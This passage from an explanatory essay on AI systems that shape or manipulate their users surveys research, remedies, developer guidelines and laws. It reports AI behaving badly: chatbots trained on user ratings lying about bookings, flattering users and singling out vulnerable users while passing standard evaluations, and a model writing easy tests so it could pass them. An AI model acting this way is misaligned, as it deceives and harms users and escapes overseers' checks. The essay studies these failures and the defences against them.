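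Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that always defects gets −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the program up to learn only from the present round, so it should defect. If it cooperated, it had learned to give up points now for a better position later, as a recommender would if it spent a week making its readers more predictable.

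Simple learners defected, as the researchers intended. Population-based training trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Large populations trained this way often learned to cooperate instead. No single copy looked ahead, but copies that happened to cooperate tended to end up in better positions, so the selection step multiplied them. Q-learning, another common method, sometimes went wrong even without selection, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

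The researchers also simulated a news service. Every article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training produced recommenders that were more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, so a company that tested a weaker version would have missed it. Krueger and colleagues built these readers to be changeable, so the experiment is evidence of how training affects changeable people but doesn't show how easily real people change.

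As one remedy, they tried moving each recommender to a different group of readers at every step, so that it could not benefit from its earlier influence on readers. This mostly worked in the small games but failed in the news service. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) later reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found a likely reason. Swapping readers slowed learning at first, which made it look safe, but it eventually produced more accurate recommenders, and readers' interests drifted further than they did without swapping.

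### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in conversation. The team further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, the new version talked to more users and collected more ratings. The team used four settings, with 28 variations in total.

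| Setting | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | News that the booking had worked | Lie about the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good in the short term | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
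| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. It had no instructions to manipulate anyone and produced the harmful answers only through random variation in its output. A few rounds of training still made them common.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then described only 2% of users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to exploit. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. An evaluator who looked at average behaviour would probably have approved it.

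Two obvious safeguards gave disappointing results. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, though not reliably. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is a small-scale example of Armstrong's point that a system forbidden to use harsh methods can look for gentle ones.

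Christiano's idea of asking an AI what it is trying to achieve might have exposed some of this behaviour. When the researchers confronted the model about treating users differently, it tended either to end the conversation or to admit that it tailored its answers. But its written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a user who asked at the wrong moment would have received a kind-sounding explanation.

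Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and accept that some were implausible, but they argue that a small minority of such people is enough to produce the effect. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which training on feedback from real people made models better at convincing them that wrong answers were right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and named an added reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause.

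### Giving no credit for a changed user

A developer who knows that training may reward a system for changing its user could try to subtract that part of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues propose training the system as if its actions could not affect "delicate" parts of the world, such as someone's political beliefs. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it.

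Suppose the assistant earns a point whenever Ruth accepts a savings suggestion. She now accepts 2 in 10. A month of articles about early retirement would raise that to 6 in 10, so ordinary training would reward the assistant for showing her the articles, by 4 extra points per 10 suggestions. A path-specific objective calculates the score using the preferences Ruth would have had without the articles. The assistant then scores 2 points per 10 suggestions whether or not it shows them, so it gains nothing by showing them.

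Let *U*(*a*, *Z*) be the score for action *a* when the delicate part of the world is in state *Z*. Let *Z*ₐ be the state that *a* would produce, and *Z*₀ the state that some default action would produce. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ). Path-specific training looks for the action with the highest *U*(*a*, *Z*₀), so the score still depends on the action but not on how the action would change Ruth's preferences.

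Harms's baseline penalises an AI for changing what someone values, whereas this approach neither rewards nor penalises the change. If Ruth reads a novel that the assistant recommended and decides to learn Portuguese, the assistant doesn't lose points, and it can respond to her new interest afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into the river. The path-specific robot calculates its score as if the person would stay put whatever it did, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

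The robot in this example walks past someone in a river, which is not good behaviour. The method stops the robot from using the person's position as a means to its goal, but doesn't give it any concern for the person.

The developer also has to estimate *Z*₀. The best option is to simulate what would happen if a trusted, harmless system were in charge. A rougher one is to assume that the person's preferences will change at their usual rate, and the crudest is to assume they won't change at all. Nobody can observe how Ruth turns out both with the articles and without them, and Farquhar and colleagues show that when effects build up over several steps, experiments alone can't identify the quantity the method needs. The developer has to make further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulation than in Ruth's daily life.

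In the simulated news service, all three options slowed the drift in readers' interests but didn't stop it. They reduced accuracy only a little and added less than 15% to training time. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, because readers grew fonder of whatever they saw. A system optimised only to interest a reader, with no reward for making him more radical, will still radicalise him if the articles that most interest him today have that effect.

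Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to be bad, a condition they call stability and have no general way to prove. The method would remove the incentive for Ruth's assistant to send the retirement articles, but it would not help with her news filter, which is already not rewarded for changing her.

### Indifference and the good explainer

Armstrong had earlier worked on a related idea called indifference, which can be achieved through compensation. Suppose an assistant will serve whichever goal Ruth settles on. Its expected score is 90 if she chooses early retirement, which is easy to plan for, and 40 if she chooses travel, so it could gain 50 points by steering her towards retirement. If the developer adds 50 points whenever she chooses travel, the expected score is 90 either way and the assistant gains nothing by steering her.

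The compensation has to be the right size. If the assistant actually expected 60 from travel, a bonus of 50 would take the total to 110 and give it a reason to push her towards Lisbon. An indifferent assistant also has no reason to protect her choice from other people, because its score would be the same if a timeshare salesman talked her into something.

Byrnes raises a deeper objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He sees a lot of appeal in an AI that provides relevant information and doesn't care what people end up wanting. But he thinks the most important use of a very capable AI will be to discover truths that are hard to grasp and explain them to people. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries another example, and in doing so optimises the listener's state of mind. An AI that didn't care what people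 believed after the conversation would give explanations that nobody could follow.

Byrnes argues that beliefs and desires are entangled, which complicates the proposal that an AI should care about a person's beliefs and be indifferent to their desires. Once Ruth understands compound interest, she may well want to save more, so an assistant that works hard to explain it is, in effect, working to change what she wants.

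For a topic like this, a developer could perhaps reward understanding without rewarding any particular decision. The assistant might earn a point if Ruth can say what each of two pensions would pay at 60 and at 67, and what each would cost her until then. It would earn the same point whichever pension she chose. The assistant could still dwell on the facts that favour one pension, but questions about both would limit how much it could leave out.

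The billionaire's charity lesson is a harder case, because somebody must decide what he ought to understand about good charities before anyone can test whether he has understood it. An examiner who cares about administrative costs would set different questions from one who cares about animals. The objection therefore defeats indifference where people most need help forming their aims, though not everywhere.

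### Which Bob should the system serve?

Path-specific objectives and indifference both need a score based on someone's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences to use when the person changes. A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an AI's choices, has a set of situations, a set of actions, and one fixed rule that assigns rewards. In their version, the person can be in different states of mind, each with its own reward rule, and the AI's actions can move the person between them.

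Their simplest example has two states. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob never wants to see such material, even if he were to become a believer. The converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing. They rate each day as follows:

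| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Bob starts out in his original state, and the AI plans for three days.

| Whose ratings count | Total if the AI never shows them | Total if it shows them daily | Better plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Bob as he is each day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Daily |
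| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Daily |

The facts are the same in every row. The answer changes only because each row uses ratings from a different version of Bob, and each version approves of the plan that produced it.

Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. After exercising, she rates it at +100 and says she would want the nudge even on days when she was too tired to agree. It may seem obvious that the original Bob should decide in his case, and many people would side with the later Diana in hers, though some would say the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone. Anyone who sides with both the original Bob and the later Diana can't be following a rule based only on the numbers,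 because the numbers are identical.

Training methods tend to favour the preferences a person has at a particular time, without anyone noticing. A recommender that learns from clicks over time uses Bob's preferences as they are each day. Chatbot training often asks people to rate a reply after reading it, which is closer to using Bob's preferences at the end, since the reply may already have changed him. A system that learns Bob's preferences once and then serves them uses the ones he had at the start.

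Using Bob's initial preferences would keep the AI from leading him into conspiracy theories, but only if he installed it before he believed in them. If he already believed them, the AI would keep him believing, and would convert him back if he recovered. A person can also start out wanting to change. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants to be a poet, and his AI could give him the push he needs. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An AI that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him for the rest of his unhappy career.

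Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find problems with all of them. The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if none of the selves the person could become would rate the result as worse than inaction. This resembles the proposal to poll a person's possible future selves, except that each self has a veto. The rule protects the original Bob, but it also leaves Diana on the sofa, because the tired Diana would object to any nudge. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

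### Looking less far ahead

Bob's example suggests another limit, on how far ahead the AI plans. If it plans for only two days and counts his ratings each day, showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 20. Changing him scores higher only from the third day, so an AI that plans less far ahead has less reason to do it.

A short planning horizon creates its own problems. Clickbait raises today's clicks but loses the site its readers' trust, so a recommender that plans one day ahead will use it. It may learn not to if it plans a year ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive for a system to influence people.

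In 2025 Farquhar, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a compromise called MONA. During training, each step is rewarded according to an overseer's judgement of whether it is a good idea for the long run, and later results add no credit to earlier steps. In one experiment a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy, because this helped it to pass them later. MONA removed this advantage, and the model didn't learn to make the tests too easy.

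Under this method, Ruth's assistant would get no reward for its January articles from the savings she agreed to in March. Somebody would have to review the articles and approve of them. The method doesn't protect against tricks that work within a single step, such as flattering the overseer. It may also reduce performance, since the system can't discover a good long-term plan that the overseer doesn't recognise as one.

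### Choosing from the top tenth

These methods are all meant to improve the target. A developer could instead assume that the target will always be slightly wrong, and limit how hard the system pursues it. An optimiser that always picks the highest-scoring option is dangerous when the score has a flaw, because that option may be one that exploits the flaw.

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It starts from a baseline distribution, such as the plans a group of human financial advisers would suggest and how often they would suggest each one. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction, *q*, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how often the advisers would suggest it. It imitates the advisers when *q* = 1 and approaches an ordinary maximiser as *q* approaches 0.

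The method comes with a guarantee. Discarding all but a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the probability of whatever remains by 1/*q*. So if the advisers would choose an action with probability *p*,

probability that the quantilizer chooses it ≤ *p*/*q*.

Suppose one piece of advice in 10,000 is a frightening lie about the client's pension, and it gets the top score for savings. A maximiser would tell it every time. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer tells it with a probability of at most 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If the lie scored too low to reach the top tenth, the quantilizer would never tell it.

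| *q* | Highest possible chance of the lie |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | Certain |

The same reasoning shows that, for any measure of harm that can't be negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the advisers. An advantage over lists of forbidden methods is that the developer doesn't need to have thought of the lie or defined manipulation.

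But the guarantee is only as good as the baseline. If the advisers worked on commission and misled one client in five, a *q* of 0.1 would allow the assistant to mislead every client. A quantilizer also gives up some benefit, because it limits the chance of choosing an exceptionally good plan as well as the chance of choosing an exceptionally effective lie.

Gradual influence is also hard to limit. Suppose a human editor picks an article that favours early retirement one time in ten, so that five in a row would appear by chance once in 100,000 sequences. If the assistant applies *q* = 0.1 to each article separately, and the retirement articles are the top-scoring tenth, it will pick one every time. If it applies *q* = 0.1 to whole sequences of five, the chance of five retirement articles is at most 1 in 10,000. So preventing a slow change in Ruth's aims requires applying the limit to long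 stretches of the assistant's behaviour, for which a trustworthy baseline is much harder to obtain.

Chatbot developers already use a method closely related to the quantilizer, called best-of-*n*. The system writes *n* answers, scores them and shows the best. With ten answers, the chance of showing any particular one is at most ten times its chance of appearing in a single attempt. In 2025 Hadi Khalaf and colleagues studied how increasing *n* affects the quality of the answers when the score measures it imperfectly. Typically the real quality rises at first and then falls, while the score keeps rising. They showed that this pattern is unavoidable for a broad class of such methods, and proposed a way to find the best stopping point. Their method needs some measurements of real quality. These are easy to get for the accuracy of a sum, but measuring Ruth's control over her own life would require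 the definition that researchers are still looking for.

### Charging the system for its impact

Another way to restrain a system is to let it pursue its target and make it pay for large effects on the world. Turner, whose non-obstruction test compares a person's chances with a system on and off, had earlier developed a penalty of this kind with colleagues. It is called attainable utility preservation, and it looks at the system's own abilities. In a simple form, the system's score for action *a* in situation *s* is

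*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × average of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*R* is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Each *Q*ᵢ measures how well the system could achieve some other goal, *i*, from then on. The formula takes the absolute value of each difference, so it penalises the system for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the assistant can sign an 18-month broadband contract for Ruth, and the developer has chosen two other goals: having £500 spare by summer and changing provider next month. If the assistant does nothing, it could score 50 on the first goal and 70 on the second. If it signs, it could score 60 and 30. The scores differ by 10 and 40, an average of 25. Signing earns a reward of 20, so its total is 20 − 25λ.

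The example has two more options. Sorting Ruth's notifications brings a reward of 5 and changes the assistant's abilities by 0.5 on average. Taking over her surroundings, as in version 8, brings a reward of 30 and changes those abilities by 60. Doing nothing scores 0.

| λ | Sort notifications | Sign the contract | Arrange her surroundings | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 15 | 18 | Arrange her surroundings |
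| 0.5 | 4.75 | 7.5 | 0 | Sign the contract |
| 1 | 4.5 | −5 | −30 | Sort notifications |
| 12 | −1 | −280 | −690 | Do nothing |

The penalty discourages a system from taking control even if nobody listed control as a harm, and the invented figures reflect this advantage. Controlling Ruth's news, diary and bank account would make the system better able to achieve almost any goal, so the penalty applies. In 2020 Turner and two colleagues tested the idea in SafeLife, a game in which living patterns spread and collapse across a grid. With a penalty based on a single randomly generated extra goal, their program did its main task and avoided many side effects. However, protecting patterns on a grid is very different from respecting people's wishes.

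The comparison with doing nothing is a choice of baseline, and there are other options:

- **The starting situation.** The system pays for any difference from how things were at the outset. It would then have a reason to stop Ruth from changing provider herself.
- **What would have happened if the system had never acted.** This allows for changes that Ruth makes herself. But a system that had saved her £100 might gain by wasting £100 later, to bring her finances back to where they would have been.
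- **Doing nothing from now on.** Turner and colleagues use this baseline, which removes the reason to undo good work. Delayed effects can escape it. Suppose the assistant schedules a month of retirement articles. It could still cancel them, so its abilities hardly change and it pays almost nothing. After that the articles go out if it does nothing, so letting them go out is free.

Byrnes points out that impact penalties, like Harms's baseline, can't separate counsel from manipulation. If Ruth learned that her employer had underpaid her pension for ten years, the news could change her plans more than any number of cleverly timed manipulative messages, so a strong penalty might stop the assistant from telling her.

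Neither *q* nor λ has a value at which help turns into control. In the table above, the assistant stops arranging Ruth's surroundings when λ passes about 0.29 and stops signing contracts at about 0.61, but these thresholds depend on the invented rewards and would move if a developer changed them. A developer who would accept a 1 in 500 chance of the frightening lie can work out that *q* must be at least 0.0001/0.002 = 0.05. But somebody has to decide how much risk to accept before using the formula, and a company that earns money from Ruth's savings may accept more than she would.

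## Writing a stopping point into rules

The company that sells Ruth's assistant could choose *q* and λ in private and change them without telling her. If it publishes its limits, outsiders can at least compare the assistant's behaviour with them. AI developers now publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and governments have begun to pass laws on what AI products may do to people.

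### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, whose current version dates from January 2026, describes the character and conduct that the company wants from its AI model, Claude. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and uses it in training. The company generally prefers judgement to firm rules, but thinks rules make sense when mistakes would be very serious, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

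Anthropic calls the firm rules hard constraints. One forbids Claude to give significant help with a biological weapons attack. Another, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), forbids it to "kill or disempower" humanity. An assistant that quietly ran one woman's evenings would be far from breaking that rule. Claude's honesty standards, which cover manipulation, are nearly as strict, but Anthropic does not make them a hard constraint.

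Manipulation here means influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their reason. Anthropic adds a rough check that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to Christiano's test, except that the model applies the check itself.

Anthropic sets only a standard for dependence, which is that relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would "endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case changes if they have told Claude they want to become a better programmer. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

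Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and to care about their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. These aims are usually compatible. If Ruth wants to fly to Lisbon, Claude can point out that the trip will use up two months' savings and then help her book it. The aims conflict in version 8 if the assistant thinks £320 a month would be better for Ruth in the long run than the £200 she chose. The assistant can appeal to her flourishing, and Ruth can appeal to her right to decide. The passage on paternalism seems to favour Ruth, but Claude has to weigh the two aims itself.

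Companies that build products on Claude can narrow what it talks about. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should assume the airline has an ordinary business reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it. An energy company could presumably tell its assistant not to recommend rival suppliers. It is less clear whether a company that sells Ruth an assistant for all her bills could give the same instruction, which she may never see.

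### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Below these values, the Model Spec ranks instructions by who can override them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the previous year's version, sets out the levels, and the revision left their order basically unchanged.

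| Level | Who can override it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | Not encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | OpenAI, or the developer | An app maker's instruction to discuss only energy bills |
| User | The user or the developer, by asking explicitly | Controlling side effects |
| Guideline | The user or the developer, even by implication | Not swearing, until someone asks for a realistic pirate |

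OpenAI added its rule on isolation and reliance in October 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* describe examples on emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. The rule is fixed only in the sense that nobody can switch it off, because a model still has to judge which remarks might make somebody reliant.

The Model Spec also contains "red lines", which are OpenAI's promises about what it will let people do with its models. One prohibits using them for "manipulation" and "undermining human autonomy", without defining either. The blogger thezvi found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October revision left the red lines unchanged.

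The addition most relevant to control covers a model that predicts what people would want if they thought for longer. OpenAI wants GPT, as the document now calls the model, to mention things a user might regret, such as sending an angry email. But GPT may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". Version 8 fails under this rule even if it correctly predicted that Ruth would eventually want to save £320, whereas a correct prediction would have excused it under the baseline of ideal reflection.

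OpenAI also limits what GPT may infer. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), if a user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, GPT can use that when it compares job offers for her, as long as it shows the assumption and lets her correct it. But if a user who has called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, GPT should report what both supporters and critics think unless he asks for slanted coverage.

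People sometimes want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Suppose Ruth tells GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse, and a week later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's approach, GPT should remind her of the instruction and check with her, then order the cake if she still wants it. This in effect gives her present choice priority over her earlier one. If she wanted a firmer limit, she would still have to rely on someone else, for example by giving her sister the password. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this.

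These protections are weaker in products that other companies build on GPT. Developers can explicitly override user-level defaults, and users often can't see what developers have written. OpenAI promises that personalisation in its own consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level. It encourages other companies to do the same but doesn't require them to.

In October OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects from root to user level, so a user can now waive it. thezvi regrets the change, though he relays an assessment from Claude Opus that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already do.

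Neither company claims that its models always behave as described, and *SpecEval* (2025) found that even the most compliant developer's model averaged only 84% compliance with that developer's own text.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

A developer can rewrite its own document whenever it likes, but not a law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and bans certain practices. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Points (a) and (b) deal with influence, and each applies only if all its elements are present.

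| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technique | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distorted behaviour | Materially distorts behaviour, as its objective or its effect | The same |
| Impaired decision | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise wouldn't have | Not required |
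| Harm | Causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others | The same |

Ruth's pounds suggest that she lives in Britain, so suppose that her assistants are also on sale in an EU country. A regulator who wanted to use point (a) against version 7 would have to go through the elements in turn:

1. **Technique.** The assistant secretly looks for the moments when Ruth is least likely to refuse. The regulator could reasonably call this manipulative. The company might answer that it only asked for messages people respond to, so nothing it did was purposeful.
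2. **Distorted behaviour.** If Ruth moves more money on tired evenings than she otherwise would, her behaviour has changed. The regulator needs to show only the effect, whatever the company wanted, but must also show that the change is material.
3. **Impaired decision.** The regulator has to show what Ruth would have decided without the timing. This is a baseline again, and only the company has the records of the messages it tried at other hours.
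4. **Significant harm.** Ruth has more in her savings account. Unless she misses her rent as a result, the case probably fails here.

Point (b) is no easier to apply. It doesn't require a hidden technique or an impaired decision, but it does require a vulnerability due to age, disability or economic situation, and being tired on a Sunday night is none of these. An assistant that looked for people deep in debt and offered them ruinous loans would fit point (b) much better.

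The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They aren't binding, but regulators will probably start from them. They treat persuasion as lawful when it is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people free to weigh it up, even if it appeals to emotion as well as reason. Whether a ban applies also depends heavily on harm. In one example, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Users may find the process difficult, but the chatbot is unlikely to do them significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply.

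Unlike Carroll and colleagues, the legislators made harm a requirement, so the law doesn't stop a system that controls people without hurting them. According to the Act's introductory recitals, harm can build up gradually, which would help a regulator deal with version 8. But the regulator would still have to explain how losing interest in Lisbon significantly harmed a woman who is solvent, healthy and fairly contented.

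### Rules for companions, and a law still to come

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services came into force on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China released for comment in December 2025 shows their approach, though the final text may differ in detail. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage with users emotionally. It barred providers from designing these services to replace people's social lives, control their psychology or get them addicted. It also barred providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to draw users into unreasonable decisions. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to remind the user to take a break.

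A regulator can check the two-hour rule with a clock, although the exact cutoff is arbitrary because autonomy doesn't suddenly change at two hours. The ban on design goals is harder to enforce, since an inspector would need to see the company's plans or how it trains the system. But the ban deals directly with the system's purpose, which neither point of Article 5 does unless there is also harm.

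The EU may add a law that fits Ruth's case better. The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design and unfair personalisation in consumer services, with a proposal scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. It won't bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Until then, older consumer law may cover some of the gap. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders to use undue influence on consumers' decisions and doesn't require significant harm.

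### Four assistants, four texts

The verdicts below are interpretations of the texts, not rulings by a company or a court. They assume that the model itself does the sorting, filtering and timing.

| Version | Claude's constitution | Model Spec | Article 5 | China's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4. Reordered notifications | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Doesn't apply |
| 6. Filtered news and adverts | Allowed if Ruth wants it and would still want it on reflection | Allowed if she explicitly asked for it | Probably allowed | Doesn't apply |
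| 7. Messages timed to mood | Forbidden, as exploiting a weakness | Probably forbidden, as manipulation | Probably allowed, for lack of harm | Applies only if the assistant acts like a companion, and then probably forbids it |
| 8. Arranged surroundings | Forbidden, though Claude must judge | Forbidden, since it decides for her | Unclear, depending on harm | As for version 7 |

The texts differ most on version 7. It conflicts with both developers' documents, but the EU's ban probably doesn't cover it. In China, the same messages might be legal from a plain banking app but illegal from a chatbot with a name and a sympathetic manner. This distinction makes some sense, because companion chatbots probably do have more influence over lonely people. It is less useful for Ruth, whose assistant can work out when she is tired without having a personality.

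For version 6, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents differ on what Ruth has to do. OpenAI's rule depends on an explicit request, which leaves a record. Anthropic's standard would let Claude consider whether she still wants the filter after six months, but nobody can look up whether she does.

The assumption above the table matters a good deal. Suppose the company uses Claude or GPT only to write a friendly sentence about moving £50 into savings, and an ordinary scheduling program picks the moment. The model has then written an honest message and had no information about the timing. OpenAI has added a rule that GPT must not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, but here the company has divided up the work. A document about a model's conduct can't fully cover a product in which the model is one component. Article 5 applies to the AI system that the company puts on the market,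 so it can cover such a product, but only if the regulator can show harm.

### Fixed rules and standards

Under a fixed rule such as "Never use my mood to choose when to write to me", Ruth knows what to expect, and an auditor could check whether data about her typing and sleep reaches the program that sends messages. But the company could follow the rule and get nearly the same result by sending its suggestions late on Sundays, when most people are tired. A standard such as "don't exploit people's weaknesses" would cover Sunday nights too, but in a live conversation the system itself has to decide what counts as a weakness.

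Anthropic also favours standards because it believes that training a model in even a narrow habit often affects the rest of its behaviour. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when emotions came up, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to put protecting itself from blame above helping. Experiments could test this belief. If it is right, a long list of rules could make a model worse at handling cases the list leaves out.

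But a model that judges for itself can judge badly, and can do so in millions of conversations at once. Some people on the forum LessWrong prefer models that simply follow instructions, because they worry that a model with long-term aims for the world could decide that the greater good requires it to evade human oversight. Byrnes's worry about an AI that gradually shifts the norms it is supposed to follow also applies more strongly to standards than to rules. Commercial interest can shift those norms too, even when the model has no fault, since the company that interprets "manipulation" may also earn more when Ruth says yes.

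Worked examples can narrow a standard. Professor Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, says Anthropic provides many, and he thinks they give people a concrete way to interpret what Claude does, although much of the constitution is broad principles. But examples help only if they are hard. thezvi complains that many of OpenAI's new ones have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do when the answer is in doubt. The user who called himself a Democrat is an easy case. A harder one would be a user who asks for news that won't upset her, in a week when all the important news is upsetting.

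The choice between a fixed rule and a standard can depend on what an outsider could check. Records can show whether a system has access to mood data, keeps a list of what it removed, or acted without approval, so a fixed rule has few drawbacks there and gives an auditor something to check. Records wouldn't be enough to judge whether the valet taught the billionaire fairly about charities. Any fixed rule for that lesson would either forbid it or miss what was wrong with it, so a standard is the only option, even though the valet might end up judging its own teaching.

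### Keeping the norms people already have

All these texts assume that somebody can write down what a good assistant should do. In 2025 two writers on LessWrong proposed starting from existing norms instead, a view they call conservative, but not in a party-political sense. They don't believe there is a right answer to what AI should optimise for. They argue that people's commitments, tastes and duties differ in kind, and that a system that puts them all on one scale will wear away the ones that score badly. They also argue that disagreement and effort help make lives meaningful, so an AI that removes all friction does damage even when everyone welcomes it.

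They would therefore give AI systems responsibilities rather than goals. Their model is free speech in the United States, where the government has a duty not to interfere with speech but no duty to maximise it. An assistant would have to keep its effects broadly acceptable and follow existing norms. Where norms conflict, it would avoid the disputed area, much as considerate people on a forum avoid inflammatory subjects. They also want limits on the speed of change, points at which people can veto it, permissions that expire, and a bar on introducing anything that people couldn't later reverse.

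For Ruth, this would mean leaving some inconveniences in place. Her friends' invitations would reach her even on evenings when she had meant to save, because friends ordinarily get to ask. The bill negotiator would probably be acceptable, since people have long employed agents to bargain for them. Version 8 would fail the reversibility test, because switching it off in December wouldn't bring back what she wanted in January.

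The proposal gives less help where norms are new or bad. For example, no settled custom covers a program that can detect when its owner is tired. One reader objected that the argument, as stated, would count against democracy, markets and mediation, which all exist to resolve conflict efficiently. The writers answered that they object to solutions that bypass people, not to people settling their own disputes. That distinction is reasonable, but it again raises the question of when a system has bypassed somebody.

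The more serious objection is that advanced AI would destroy the conditions that sustain the norms. People put up with neighbours whose values they dislike partly because they depend on one another for food, work and protection. If AI could supply all of these, those who controlled it would have much less reason to compromise. Groups that kept the old friction would also lose ground to groups that dropped it, even if nobody broke a rule. This objection extends Gwern's economic argument against tool AI to whole communities.

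One of the writers largely accepted this. He expects that present values won't survive superintelligence if it arrives as people usually imagine, which he considers a reason not to build it. He and his co-author don't claim to know how to preserve the norms, and they admit that people might gradually vote the friction away. For a superintelligence, then, the proposal describes norms worth keeping without explaining how to keep them. Ruth's assistant is an easier case, because her friends, her employer and the courts will still be there next year whatever it does, and they can object if it goes too far.

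## Testing whether a deployed system has gone too far

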